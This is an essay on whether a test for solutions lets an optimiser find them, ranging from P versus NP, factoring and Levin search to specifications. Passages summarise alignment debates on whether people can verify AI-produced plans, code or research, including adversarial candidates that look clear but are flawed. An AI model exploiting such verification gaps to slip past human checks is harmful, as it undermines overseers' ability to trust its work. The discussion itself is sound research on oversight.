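# Specifications as verifiers: does a test for solutions tell an optimiser how to find them?

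## Verifiers, specifications and search: the basic terms

Suppose a dependable test separates good solutions to a problem from bad ones. Is the test a specification of the goal, and is it enough for a machine to find a solution? Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation it takes to solve problems, has addressed versions of these questions since the early 1970s. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, have debated them more recently and with less agreement.

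Factoring shows that testing a solution can be much easier than finding one. In September 2026 an engineer, Eric Lu, posted 130 digits on X, followed by the words "divides RSA-260", as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported. RSA-260 is a 260-digit product of two large primes. It belongs to a series of challenge numbers for gauging the security of RSA encryption, which rests on the difficulty of factoring. According to *New RSA number factored*, it is the largest of the series that anyone has factored. An ordinary laptop can confirm Lu's claim in well under a second by dividing RSA-260 by his number and finding no remainder. The check does not depend on how he found the digits, and Scientific American was still asking whether he had really used "good old paper and pencil". Finding such digits can take far longer. The computation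 for the previous record, RSA-250, ran for a few months, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), and that record had stood since February 2020, as PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026) notes.

The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* groups sudoku with factoring as a task whose solutions are easier to check than to find, since a finished grid takes moments to check. Many other tasks lack this asymmetry. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and a new diet is harder to check than to propose. Recommending bison and broccoli takes one line, but a trial of whether the diet is good for people would take years.

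### Four tasks for one verifier

A candidate is anything proposed as a solution, such as a number, a proof, a program or a plan. A verifier is a procedure V(x, y) that takes a problem x and a candidate y and returns yes if y solves x, and no otherwise. In factoring, x is the number to factor, and V accepts y when y lies strictly between 1 and x and divides x without remainder. Farhat (2026), in *The Complexity of Finding Additional Solutions*, calls x the instance and y the witness. Cook (2022), in *The P Versus NP Problem*, the Clay Mathematics Institute's official statement of that problem, uses a checking relation R(x, y).

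A specification defines which candidates count as solutions. For factoring, the verifier and the specification coincide, because the rule that V applies is the definition of a proper divisor. A verifier can also differ from the specification. For example, one with a faulty divider that ignored remainders smaller than 5 would accept 2 as a divisor of 1,001. This is a false acceptance, in which the verifier accepts a candidate that is not a solution.

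The number 1,001 is small enough to illustrate four different tasks. It equals 7 × 11 × 13, so its proper divisors above 1 are 7, 11, 13, 77, 91 and 143.

Checking is the least of them. Someone proposes 77, a single division gives 13 with nothing left over, and V accepts.

Deciding means settling whether any solution exists at all, here whether 1,001 has a proper divisor above 1. One might expect that this requires finding one, but it does not. By a theorem of Fermat's, if p is an odd prime then 2 raised to the power p − 1 leaves remainder 1 on division by p. Dividing 2^1000 by 1,001 leaves 562. So 1,001 is not prime, and the calculation has produced no divisor. (Fermat's test misses some composite numbers; a slower and more elaborate algorithm handles them all.)

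Finding means producing some y that V accepts, and any of the six will do. The difference between deciding and finding matters a good deal here. Cook explains that a fast algorithm can tell whether a number is composite, but theorists think it unlikely that an ordinary computer can find the factors fast. Everybody knew that RSA-260 had factors, for example, but nobody had found one.

A fast procedure for answering a different yes/no question, "does x have a divisor between 1 and a?" for any a, would close that gap. Repeatedly halving the range would then find the smallest prime divisor, with about ten answers for 1,001 and at most about 862 for RSA-260. Cook describes a similar trick for satisfiability, the problem of making a logical formula true by choosing true or false for each of its variables. Given a fast way to decide whether a formula can be made true, one can fix the variables one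 at a time, each time keeping a value that leaves the rest satisfiable. Whether a fast yes/no test helps find a solution therefore depends on which question it answers.

V accepts both 77 and 143, so finding the best solution also requires a scoring function, which gives each candidate a number so that candidates can be ranked. If the score is size, the best divisor is 143. Confirming this requires checking that 143 divides 1,001 and that 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 do not, because any larger divisor would have to pair with a factor smaller than 7.

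Finding another solution when some are already known can be a different task from finding the first. Farhat constructs a problem in which it is easy to find a first solution, and easy to find another given any fixed number of known ones. But if the list of known solutions can be any length, finding one more is as hard as any search problem with a fast verifier.

### P, NP and the reason for defining a class by checking

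Complexity theorists measure an algorithm's speed by counting its steps in the worst case and asking how that count grows with the length of the input. In long division, doubling the number of digits roughly quadruples the work. The work grows much faster for the crudest way to find a factor of x, which is to try every number up to the square root of x. Adding two digits to x multiplies the number of trials by ten, and RSA-260 would require more than 10^129 of them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is bounded by some fixed power of the input length. Theorists generally treat polynomial-time algorithms as feasible, but this is a rough criterion. Cook points out that a program needing n^100 steps would never finish even on an input of length 10.

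P is the class of yes/no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes/no problems whose "yes" answers have short, easily checked evidence. More exactly, a problem belongs to NP if there is a polynomial-time verifier V and a fixed power k such that the answer for x is yes precisely when V(x, y) accepts some y no longer than |x|^k, where |x| is the length of x. The definition does not include a method for finding y.

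The omission goes back to the origin of the name, "nondeterministic polynomial time". Theorists first defined NP using imaginary machines that have more than one possible move at each step and accept an input if any sequence of moves leads to acceptance. Such a machine can guess a candidate and then check it. The definition counts no time for searching among the guesses, so NP contains the problems that would be easy if search took no time. Nearly all the time that does count goes to the check, so requiring only a fast verifier defines the same class.

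Every problem in P is also in NP, because a verifier can ignore the candidate and solve the problem itself. The P versus NP question is whether the converse holds, so that every yes/no problem with easily checked evidence can be solved in polynomial time. Cook notes that if P = NP, every search problem whose solutions are easy to check also has a polynomial-time algorithm. Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP, partly because programmers and engineers, with strong commercial motives, have searched for decades for fast algorithms for satisfiability and the many problems equivalent to it, and have found none.

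Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a proof of the algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, which a computer had checked step by step in the proof language Lean. It shows that computing the permanent of a matrix (ad + bc in the two-by-two case) using only additions and multiplications takes more operations than any polynomial allows, although the similar determinant (ad − bc) is easy to compute. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports a caveat from Anthropic's documentation that no human mathematician had checked the proof.

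Specialists disagree about how much closer this brings a solution to the original question, P versus NP. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow writes that it is still "far out of reach for man or machine", because algebraic calculations may be much weaker than ordinary ones, so a limit on algebraic calculations need not apply to ordinary ones. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". He offers this as a hunch based on the recent pace of results, and it does not answer Fortnow's technical point.

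### Base rates and bits of selection

P and NP describe how work grows over a whole family of problems. For a single problem, it helps to measure how rare the solutions are. For example, a lock with ten dials of ten digits each has 10^10 (ten billion) settings, and exactly one opens it. The lock itself is the verifier, since pulling on it shows whether a setting is correct. Someone who can test settings but cannot look inside the lock has yes/no access, meaning that they can submit candidates and see the verdict but cannot read how the verifier works.

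An optimiser is any process that searches for candidates which a verifier accepts or a scoring function ranks high. The part of a solver that produces the candidates is the proposer, and its base rate is the share of its candidates that are real solutions. A proposer that spins the dials at random has a base rate of 1 in 10^10. The bits of selection are the logarithm to base 2 of 1 divided by the base rate:

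log2(10^10) = 10 × log2(10) ≈ 33.2 bits.

One bit corresponds to halving the field. Thirty-three halvings bring ten billion settings down to slightly more than one.

The base rate depends on the proposer as well as the lock. If a burglar has learnt the first four digits and varies only the other six, the base rate rises to 1 in a million and the bits of selection fall to about 19.9. If one of those four digits is wrong, the base rate is zero and no amount of selection among the candidates will open the lock.

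Bits of selection measure how much narrowing a solution requires, not how long the narrowing takes. On the lock, with yes/no access and no hints, the two are closely tied. Each refusal eliminates one setting, so a systematic search needs about five billion trials on average, or some 160 years at one trial a second. Factoring takes far less work than its bits of selection would suggest. Both prime factors of RSA-260 have 130 digits, so a proposer that drew 130-digit numbers at random would face about 431 bits of selection, and nobody could ever make that many guesses. Yet *New RSA number factored* puts the security of a key this size at 74 bits, the same as an encryption key with 2^74 possible values. That is an enormous amount of work but a tiny fraction of 2^431, because the known factoring methods exploit the arithmetic of x instead of proposing divisors blindly.

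### Three questions in one

"Is a verifier enough?" combines three questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

For divisors, the verifier fixes the goal, but for most things that people want, a procedure that reliably recognises success is itself hard to find, as the diet shows. Cook makes the same point by imagining that P = NP and that the proof came with a practical algorithm. A computer could then find a formal proof of any theorem that has one of reasonable length, because formal proofs are easy to check. Success in designing aeroplane wings or composing music would still depend on how well an efficient algorithm could recognise a good result.

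With no limit on time, a verifier can be enough to find any solution that exists but not enough to establish that none does. Trying every setting will open the lock. Trying every candidate also works for any problem in NP, because the limit on the length of y leaves only finitely many. Without such a limit, the search may never end. Suppose x is a computer program, y is a number of steps, and V runs the program for y steps and accepts if it has stopped by then. Trying 1, 2, 3 and so on will find a solution if there is one. If the program runs for ever, so does the search, and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop.

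The lock and RSA-260 both have a perfect verifier and a finite list of candidates, but searching for their solutions takes different amounts of work because of what the solver can use besides the verifier's verdicts.

Alignment researchers have disagreed on all three. The disagreement matters because, if a verifier were enough, anyone who had built a good judge of outcomes would only have the engineering left, which is to attach it to a strong optimiser and collect the plans it approves. One commenter on the forum post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* defends a similar view for typical machine learning problems, arguing that whoever can distinguish good answers can find them "modulo some amount of engineering work". Another replies that functions built to be hard to reverse are a clear counterexample. The post places the difficulty in finding a good plan. It also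 raises the question of whether people could tell harmful plans from harmless ones. That doubt about the judge recurs in a separate argument over whether a system that judges outcomes as people would has thereby captured human values.

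## What counts as a specification of a goal

McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, calls a problem well-defined if there is a test for proposed solutions (*The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, written in 1952 and published in 1956). This test, or verifier, must confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps, but it may either reject a wrong one or run forever.

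Any such test is a computation, so McCarthy describes solving a problem as running a function backwards. The solver has a function f and a wanted result r, and looks for an n such that f(n) = r. To factor 1,001, for example, f multiplies two whole numbers larger than 1, and the solver looks for a pair whose product is 1,001, such as 7 and 143. For the ten-dial lock, f(n) is 1 if n is the setting that opens it and 0 otherwise, and the solver looks for the n for which f(n) = 1.

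*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the document that gave the field its name, gives nearly the same definition. It calls a problem well-defined if a machine can test whether a proposed answer is valid. It adds that the obvious method, trying all possible answers in order, is inefficient.

By this definition, a person can understand a problem exactly and have no idea how to solve it. McCarthy remarks that a property is useful mainly when it provides a way to list the things that have it, because the solver then never has to look at the others. Dividing by 2 tests whether a number is even, but doubling each whole number in turn lists the even numbers without ever producing an odd one. In a 1982 commentary, he recalls that he wrote the paper to clarify what "problem" means. He considered only methods that work backwards from the test, with no knowledge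 of the subject or the world, an idea that he says "didn't seem promising" even at the time.

The commentary also mentions a restriction that he had not discussed in 1956, under which the solver may only compute the test's values. The solver then gets only yes/no answers, like a burglar who can pull on the lock but has no drawing of its mechanism from which to read off the combination.

In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) say that stating a problem requires both a test for solutions and a generator, a process that produces potential solutions. Solving the problem means generating something that passes the test. They offer this as an answer to a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*, where Meno asks how anyone can look for something he does not know, and how he would recognise it if he found it. The test lets him recognise a solution, and the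 generator gives him candidates to try. Newell and Simon add that knowing how to test something does not mean knowing how to construct it.

They are closer to McCarthy than this suggests, because his solver has a generator too. It counts through the integers, which can encode any candidate. A generator sets the range of candidates, which affects what the goal is, because without a range the test may be meaningless. For example, six whole numbers between 1 and 1,001 divide 1,001 without remainder, but if fractions are allowed as divisors and as quotients, every fraction except zero does. The generator also sets the order in which candidates appear, but this affects only the search.

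Newell and Simon illustrate the value of a good order with simple equations such as 5X + 2 = 3X + 12. The test is to substitute a number for X and check whether the two sides are equal. A crude generator would propose numbers at random. A better one subtracts 3X from both sides, subtracts 2, and divides by 2, arriving at X = 5 without proposing any wrong numbers. Every step preserves the solution, so the generator already contains part of the test.

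Newell and Simon use chess as their example of a good test with no good generator. Checkmate is easy to recognise, but nobody knows how to generate a strategy that forces it: "Move generators there are; winning move generators there are not." However, the test for checkmate applies to a position on the board, whereas the candidate they describe is a strategy, a plan that covers every reply the opponent might make. Confirming that a strategy always wins could mean following far more lines of play than any computer can examine. Newell and Simon note that chess programs search to evaluate moves, not to propose them. The rules of chess define a winning strategy exactly but do not provide a practical way to check one.

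### Descriptions of a result and descriptions of a method

A specification usually describes a result, and a solver has to turn it into a method. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) called the correlation between state descriptions and process descriptions basic to an organism's capacity to act purposefully on its environment. He described a circle both ways. As a state, it is the set of all points at the same distance from a given point. As a process, it is what a compass draws when one arm stays fixed and the other rotates back to its starting point. Blueprints and chemical formulas describe states, while recipes and the equations of chemical reactions describe processes.

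The description of the state does not always give the easier check. It does for a circle, since anyone can measure distances from the centre, but it may not for a product of exactly two primes. Whoever made RSA-260 only had to choose two large primes and multiply them, which takes a computer an instant. Nobody knows a fast general way to confirm from such a number alone that it is a product of exactly two primes, but the check is easy if the two primes are written beside it. How hard a goal is to verify therefore depends on what comes with the candidate.

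Many practical problems begin without a settled description of the result. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, lists six marks of a well structured problem. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanisable process for applying it. The solver must also be able to represent the starting point, the goal and everything in between, the available moves, and whatever it may learn on the way. If the solution involves acting on the world, the solver's representation must reflect the laws of nature with complete accuracy. All of this must require only a practicable amount of computation.

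Simon's criterion is a specification in the sense used here, and his process for applying it is a verifier. An architect designing an original house starts with neither. The range of possible houses has no clear boundary (Simon's list of building materials includes ice and camel hides), and some relevant information turns up only late in the work, almost by accident. Architects make models partly to see relations between the parts that they could not see in the plans. Even a design that passes every check on paper can fail. For example, the roofs of Frank Lloyd Wright's houses often leaked, which Simon thinks Wright probably did not intend.

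Simon does not conclude that designing a house and proving a theorem are different kinds of problem. A mechanical proof checker provides the criterion for a theorem in formal logic, but a human prover may use an analogy or a new notation that nobody had listed among the available resources. In chess, "best move" has an exact meaning in principle, but a program has to replace it with the move that scores highest on some approximate measure, so it solves a different problem from the one its users care about. Simon thinks it is hardly an exaggeration to say that no problem is well structured until somebody has formalised it for a solver.

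### Precise goals that no verifier covers

In formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves facts about programs, a specification is a predicate on programs, meaning a statement that is true of some programs and false of the rest. "p sorts lists" might become "for every list of numbers, p stops and returns a list in ascending order that contains the same numbers, each the same number of times". Each condition rules out programs that don't sort. Without the condition about containing the same numbers, a program that always returned an empty list would qualify. Without the word "stops", a program that ran forever might also qualify, because it would never return a list that was out of order.

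The statement is exact, but the words "for every list" make it difficult to check. Trying a thousand lists leaves infinitely many untried. A proof can cover them all, and a computer can check the proof, but somebody must first find it. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it meets the specification, partly because the specification requires that the program stops, and deciding whether an arbitrary program stops is the halting problem.

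"This program halts" is a precise goal, and it meets McCarthy's definition because running a program that halts is enough to confirm that it does. Turing's theorem shows that no verifier can correctly answer yes or no for every program. "This program never halts" is just as precise, but it fails even McCarthy's weaker requirement, because no test can confirm it for every program that never halts.

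A post on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI alignment, uses halting programs as a counterexample to the widespread belief that checking is easier than producing. Anyone can write a program that prints "hello" and stops, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether it halts. The conjecture that P ≠ NP is often cited to support this belief, but it suggests at most the much weaker claim that checking is easier than producing among problems whose solutions are easy to check, since NP contains only such problems.

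The logic is correct, but the comparison is uneven because the program's writer chooses one convenient case, while the verifier has to handle every case anybody might submit. Several commenters on the post said the writer should supply evidence along with the program. The number of steps the program takes would be enough, though checking it could be slow.

Another reply is that the checker should refuse any unclear case. Suppose someone orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments and perhaps some philosophy about what "tall" means, but the customer can instead ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts may receive one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and halts only if it finds one. The customer can ask for another program without settling whether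 those axioms are consistent.

In effect, this reply replaces "halts" with a narrower goal, "obviously halts". One crude version accepts only programs that have no loops and never call themselves. Every program it accepts halts, but it also rejects many programs that halt. Websites use a similar method when they let visitors write comments only in a limited formatting language, because it is much harder to decide whether arbitrary web code is harmless. Narrowing the goal loses little as long as some solutions are obvious, but it fails if none of the solutions worth having are.

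The post's author answered that refusing unclear cases offers little protection against an adversary, who will look for a candidate that seems clear but is wrong. The checker will then accept it confidently and not ask again. The author thinks the problem comes from having to be right about every possible input. Reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because reviewers do not have to catch every error, and almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried the death penalty.

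The critic replied that by that standard nobody would be competent to write a paper either. The critic's main argument was that checkers can have help. A security hole in a large program may be extremely hard to find, but it is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. An AI system could therefore search for flaws while people confirm the ones it reports. The critic had looked at some results of the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking code that misbehaves, and said that laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once someone had explained them.

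This is a good argument about flaws that someone has found, but as another participant pointed out, it gives less support to the claim that a program has none. A single flaw is short, checkable evidence that a program is bad, but in general there is no equally short evidence that a program has no flaws. People can keep finding and repairing flaws indefinitely without showing that none remain.

The two sides also disagreed about what the available examples prove. The post's author argued that people would mostly fail to notice the flaws that are hardest to confirm, so having seen few of them is weak evidence that they are rare. The critic suggested looking for intermediate cases, such as flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and settling disputed ones by attacking the software. That seems the better way to find out, since the contest entries are only a small sample and were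 written by human programmers.

### Recognising what nobody has defined

Halting is easy to define but has no general verifier. Conversely, people may be able to recognise a good thing that they cannot define. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* is an essay comparing its author's expectations about AI with those of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The author guesses that Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally "easy", and argues that if it is, delegating work is fundamentally viable. The author then examines the idea using ordinary household goods.

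Participants then discussed whether someone shopping for a refrigerator could write a logical formula that is true only of the refrigerator that is best by the buyer's own long-term values. One participant had no idea how to begin writing one. Even including a perfect physical simulation of the buyer in the formula would not help, because what people say they value and what they choose can both differ from what they value in the long run.

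Another participant replied that complexity theory doesn't apply to such a case, because P and NP are classes of problems already stated as computations. On this view, the whole difficulty is stating the goal. If the buyer could write down a quick procedure for scoring refrigerators, the rest would be trivial, since a shop has few enough models to score them all and pick the one with the highest score.

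Suppose a refrigerator buyer can look over any model and reliably say whether it will do, but cannot give a rule. The buyer's judgement counts as a specification if a specification is whatever fixes which candidates count as solutions, and if the buyer would always give the same verdict on the same model. It also fits Newell and Simon's definition, with the buyer as the test and the showroom as the generator. It would fit McCarthy's definition if a machine could reproduce the buyer's verdicts. The buyer's problem would not meet Simon's criteria for a well structured problem, because nobody has a definite criterion or a mechanical way of applying one.

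The verdicts specify exactly which models this buyer approves of in the shop. But the buyer presumably wants a model that will still be satisfactory in five years, and cannot see in the shop that a shelf will crack in the third year. If the goal is approval in the shop, the buyer is a perfect verifier, but if the goal is lasting satisfaction, the buyer makes false acceptances. An observer cannot tell from the verdicts which goal is the real one, and needs something else, such as the buyer's later regret, to call an approval mistaken.

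A recogniser can therefore serve as the specification only if its approval is all that anyone wants. A person choosing a colour for a wall may be in that position. With most purchases, approval is evidence about a goal that lies outside it. (The same issue arises when a language model predicts what people would approve of.)

A recogniser is also less useful to a maker than an equally accurate written rule. A manufacturer who knows that a refrigerator must fit a gap 60 centimetres wide can design for it, while one who hears only "no" from a buyer has to guess whether the width, the price or the handle was at fault. The buyer's "no", like the lock's failure to open, doesn't reveal the reason.

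Some people who say that checking is easier than producing do not regard hidden defects in household goods as an objection, because their claim is comparative. A refrigerator may well have defects its buyer missed, but this counts against delegation only if building a better one would have been easier for the buyer than noticing the defects. Their opponents answer that makers will deliver the properties buyers can easily check, and that these leave out some things that matter, such as ergonomics. I see no conflict between the two positions. The comparative claim is a reason to leave refrigerators to manufacturers, but it does not guarantee that the refrigerators will be good.

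A clear definition and unlimited computing power may still not be enough, because information can be missing. One participant imagined a hundred workers building an expensive product that fails if any of them makes a mistake. When the product fails, the worker who made a backup connector still cannot tell whether the connector was to blame, because finding the faulty part would be a large and costly project.

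### Good enough and best

The refrigerator buyer wanted to find the best model, which is a more demanding goal than finding a good one. McCarthy noticed this difficulty too, and says that a problem is not well-defined in his sense if some answers are more satisfactory than others and there is no way to decide in a reasonable time whether the one in hand can be improved.

The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, in which a salesman must visit a number of cities and return home by the shortest possible route. Suppose there are 20 cities and someone proposes a tour. Adding up its 20 distances is enough to check that it is at most 1,000 kilometres long. Checking that it is the shortest requires knowing something about all the other tours. There are 19!/2 tours in total, or about 6 × 10^16, if a tour and its reverse count as one. A computer that measured a billion tours a second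 would need nearly two years to measure them all.

Better methods handle 20 cities easily, but the worst-case running time of every known method that always finds the shortest tour grows faster than any polynomial in the number of cities. No one knows of a kind of short evidence that would always prove that a shortest tour is the shortest, either. If such evidence existed and a computer could check it in polynomial time, every problem in NP would have short, checkable evidence for its "no" answers as well as its "yes" answers, which most complexity theorists doubt.

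Choosing a refrigerator is difficult because nobody can write down the score, even though a shop has only a few to compare. Choosing a tour is difficult because there are too many to score them all, although the score is obviously the tour's length.

"Scores at least t" thus has an easy verifier whenever the score is easy to compute, but "has the best score" may not. For tours, where shorter is better, the threshold is a maximum length. We can find the best score by asking whether any solution meets each of a series of thresholds. Suppose that all distances are whole kilometres and the best tour found so far is 1,000 kilometres long. We first ask whether there is a tour of at most 500 kilometres. If there is, we ask about 250, and if not, about 750. Halving the range each time finds the length of the shortest tour after about ten questions, just as halving located the smallest prime divisor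 of 1,001. If the shortest length is 742, we end with a "yes" for 742 and a "no" for 741.

However, the verifier only checks a tour that somebody has already found, while these questions are about whether a tour exists. It can confirm a "yes" that comes with a tour by adding up the tour's distances, but a "no" has to come from a solver that can rule out every tour below the threshold.

With the verifier and an ordinary proposer, one can still lower the threshold each time a shorter tour appears. The length might fall to 800 kilometres, then 760, then 742, where the search stalls. The verifier has correctly approved every improvement, but its approvals don't show whether 742 is the minimum or the proposer is not good enough to find 741.

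Some goals have no best candidate. For every number t there is a larger prime, so there is no largest prime. In such cases, a search can reach the goal only if the goal is a threshold. Practical goals often have thresholds anyway. A delivery firm may accept any tour that gets its van home by five o'clock, and someone who needs a refrigerator this week will probably settle for one that fits the kitchen and keeps food cold. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and a firm that sets its maximum tour length too high will pay for petrol it did not need to burn.

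### Which is harder, stating the goal or reaching it?

Alignment researchers disagree about which part of the task takes the most work. A participant in one forum debate argued that specifying what a program should do is usually about as difficult, in practice, as writing the program, and gave this as the fundamental reason why "nobody uses" formal verification. In the refrigerator discussion, a participant made a stronger claim about hiring a contractor to write code. This participant argued that stating the desired behaviour in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code, assuming the customer understood the behaviour well enough to state it at all, and that a security expert would still distrust the assumptions behind the proof.

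"Nobody" is an exaggeration, since chip designers and makers of safety-critical software do use formal verification. Neither participant offered figures for how much work a specification takes, but it can be nearly as much as writing the program or far less. If a program calculates postage from a tariff with 200 prices, an exact specification has to contain all 200, and the program contains little else, so writing one is nearly the same as writing the other. For sorting, a one-sentence specification covers every program, including fast ones that took ingenuity to invent. The gap is enormous in chess, where a few pages of rules define exactly what counts as a winning strategy, but nobody has written one down.

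Mathematics is mostly like chess, in that the goal is much easier to state than to reach. The statement VP ≠ VNP is short compared with any known proof of it. Anyone who trusts Lean to check Anthropic's proof must still check that the definitions and the final statement mean what they should, but need not follow each step. The claim that specifications take as much work as code is plausible for programs that mainly record a long series of decisions about what somebody wants, which probably include much commercial software, but it is wrong where the hard part is finding a method.

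A specification can also be short because it is incomplete. If a programmer specified sorting only as "the output is in ascending order", a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy the specification. Leaving something out can be deliberate. "This program never reads memory that does not belong to it" does not describe what the program is for, but it excludes a whole class of security holes and applies unchanged to thousands of programs.

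Reuse of this kind supports a point that Simon made in 1973. He considered the suggestion that the real problem solving happens while people structure a problem, with little left to do afterwards. He and Newell had answered that, if so, only the first in a series of similar tasks would be a problem, because its structure would carry over to the others. Yet the fortieth puzzle in a chess book can be as hard as the first. Simon nevertheless granted that much of the effort goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them afterwards. He gave no measurements either, but his argument explains why the answer may depend on how often a specification is used. A specification that takes a lot of work to write can be worthwhile if it will serve for a thousand programs.

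The specification alignment researchers would most like to have is a formal property that guarantees an AI system is aligned. In one exchange, a participant argued that the main bottleneck is getting from the informal idea to this formal property, and that building a system to satisfy it would then be much easier, probably with help from AI. The other participant agreed that a reliable way to formalise the idea would be valuable, but thought it less urgent, because people judge research and engineering work without complete formal definitions, and judging work is often easier than doing it. On this view, researchers could start with AI systems that follow instructions, use them for alignment research, and decide later what the target should be.

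This plan depends on people recognising good alignment research before they can define alignment, much as the buyer had to recognise a good refrigerator. A participant in a related debate doubted that they could, because informal arguments that look good but contain hidden flaws convince people too easily. The participant added that formalising the arguments would be very difficult and would not help much. A computer can check that a system has a formally stated property, but the claim that this property is what people mean by "aligned" would still rest on an informal argument.

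## How a verifier can be turned into a solver by trying every program

The simplest argument that a verifier is enough is that a computer can generate every candidate and check each one. If candidates are strings of b bits, the search takes at most 2^b checks. For the ten-dial lock, b is about 33.2, so the search takes at most 10^10 pulls.

Guessing part of the answer does not reduce the expected work. A burglar who picks the first four digits at random has only a million settings left to try, but those four digits have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, measure the work by dividing the length of a successful run by its probability. Here that is a million divided by 1/10,000, or 10^10, which is the total number of settings on the lock. They call this measure "proper time" and prove that a machine that never guesses can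 find the same solution in at most about twice that many steps.

### Hard problems with fast checks need long solutions

Enumeration also puts a limit on how hard a problem can be. Kaptein (2025), in *A Verifier Hierarchy*, compares it with the fastest solver there is. Let C be the time for one check and S the time the fastest solver needs in the worst case. Enumeration is itself a solver, and it takes about 2^b × C, so the fastest solver cannot take longer:

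S ≤ 2^b × C, and therefore b ≥ log2(S/C).

If a check takes one second and the fastest solver needs a year, or about 31.5 million seconds, the solutions must be at least 25 bits long. If they had only 20 bits, trying all of them would take 12 days, so the fastest solver would not need a year.

A problem can have a long solution and still be easy. The sum of two 900-digit numbers is about 3,000 bits long, and a computer finds it instantly. If the known factoring methods were the fastest possible, the inequality would require the factors of RSA-260 to be at least roughly 74 bits long, but they are actually more than 430 bits long.

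One of Kaptein's examples shows how much the inequality depends on S. The task is to recognise strings that consist of a shorter string repeated, such as "abcabcabc". A verifier that receives the length of the repeated part needs about n steps for a string of n characters, and writing that length down takes about log2(n) bits. Standard string-matching methods also find the repeated part in about n steps, so S/C is roughly constant and the inequality requires only a few bits. It would require log2(n²/n) = log2(n) bits if the fastest solver had to try every possible length, which takes about n² steps, but Kaptein only assumes, for illustration, that solving takes longer than checking. Using the inequality requires a proof that every solver is slow, and nobody has proved that any problem in NP needs more than polynomial time.

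A problem is easy if its solutions are short enough and can be checked quickly. If inputs of length n have solutions of at most 3 × log2(n) bits, there are at most about n³ candidates, and trying them all with a fast check takes polynomial time. Enumeration can still take too long when solutions grow more slowly than the input. Solutions of √n bits, for example, leave 2^√n candidates, which is more than any polynomial in n once n is large. Enumeration therefore does not support Kaptein's suggestion that P would equal NP if the hardest problems in NP had solutions that grew more slowly than the input.

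### Running every program at once

Enumeration uses no information about the problem except the verifier's verdicts. It would try candidate divisors of RSA-260 in the same order as for any other number. Trakhtenbrot, who had worked on exhaustive search in the Soviet Union, recalled in a 1984 history that he and his colleagues saw no reason to fix the order, and that it seemed natural to them for it to depend on the input x.

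Leonid Levin did this by enumerating programs instead of candidates. Each program reads x, computes for a while and may print a candidate. One might print 7 whatever x is, another might try divisors in order, and a third might be a factoring method that nobody has discovered.

Levin's *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973) is about search problems whose solutions are short and quick to check, as in the definition of NP. The paper is better known for another result, which Cook reached independently, that certain search problems are as hard as any with a fast verifier. Its second theorem states that every problem with a fast verifier has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor and an added term at most polynomial in the length of x. The two-page paper does not describe the algorithm, which Trakhtenbrot thinks is partly why the theorem received less attention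 than it deserved. He adds that his own group in Novosibirsk never learned of Levin's algorithm, and that one member, Sazonov, later published an algorithm of his own.

*Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide, introduces the idea with two algorithms, A and B. If nobody knows which is faster on a given input, a computer can run both at half speed and stop when either finishes. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone.

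There are infinitely many programs, so they cannot all have equal shares. Levin's search gives a program of l bits the share 2^−l. These shares never add up to more than 1 if no program is the beginning of another. To see why, imagine flipping a coin forever and writing down the results as a string of 0s and 1s. The string begins with a particular program of l bits with probability 2^−l. It can begin with at most one program, so these probabilities add up to at most 1.

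The search then has three steps:

1. Start every program on x, giving program p the share 2^−l(p) of the computer's time, where l(p) is its length in bits.
2. Whenever a program prints a candidate y, run V(x, y), and charge the time of the check to that program's share.
3. If V accepts, output y and stop everything. Otherwise, discard the program and carry on.

The computer has to divide its time among the programs because some of them never stop, and no algorithm can identify all of those in advance. If it ran the programs one after another, it would get stuck on the first one that never stops. Achille and Soatto show that even if those programs were excluded, picking one at random and running it to the end would take infinite time on average, because some very unlikely programs run for so long.

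### The bound and its constant

Suppose p solves the problem for this x, and that running it and checking its answer takes t steps. Since p receives 2^−l(p) of the time, it has had its t steps once the whole search has used

2^l(p) × t

steps. The search stops at that point at the latest, and earlier if another program succeeds first. The same argument works for every correct solver, so the bound holds for whichever one gives the smallest total.

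An ordinary computer has to take turns. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a version with a budget that starts at 2 steps and doubles each round. In every round, each program starts again from the beginning and gets its share of the budget. With only four programs, whose codes are 0, 10, 110 and 111, the shares are as follows:

| Budget for the round | Program 0 | Program 10 | Program 110 | Program 111 |
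|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

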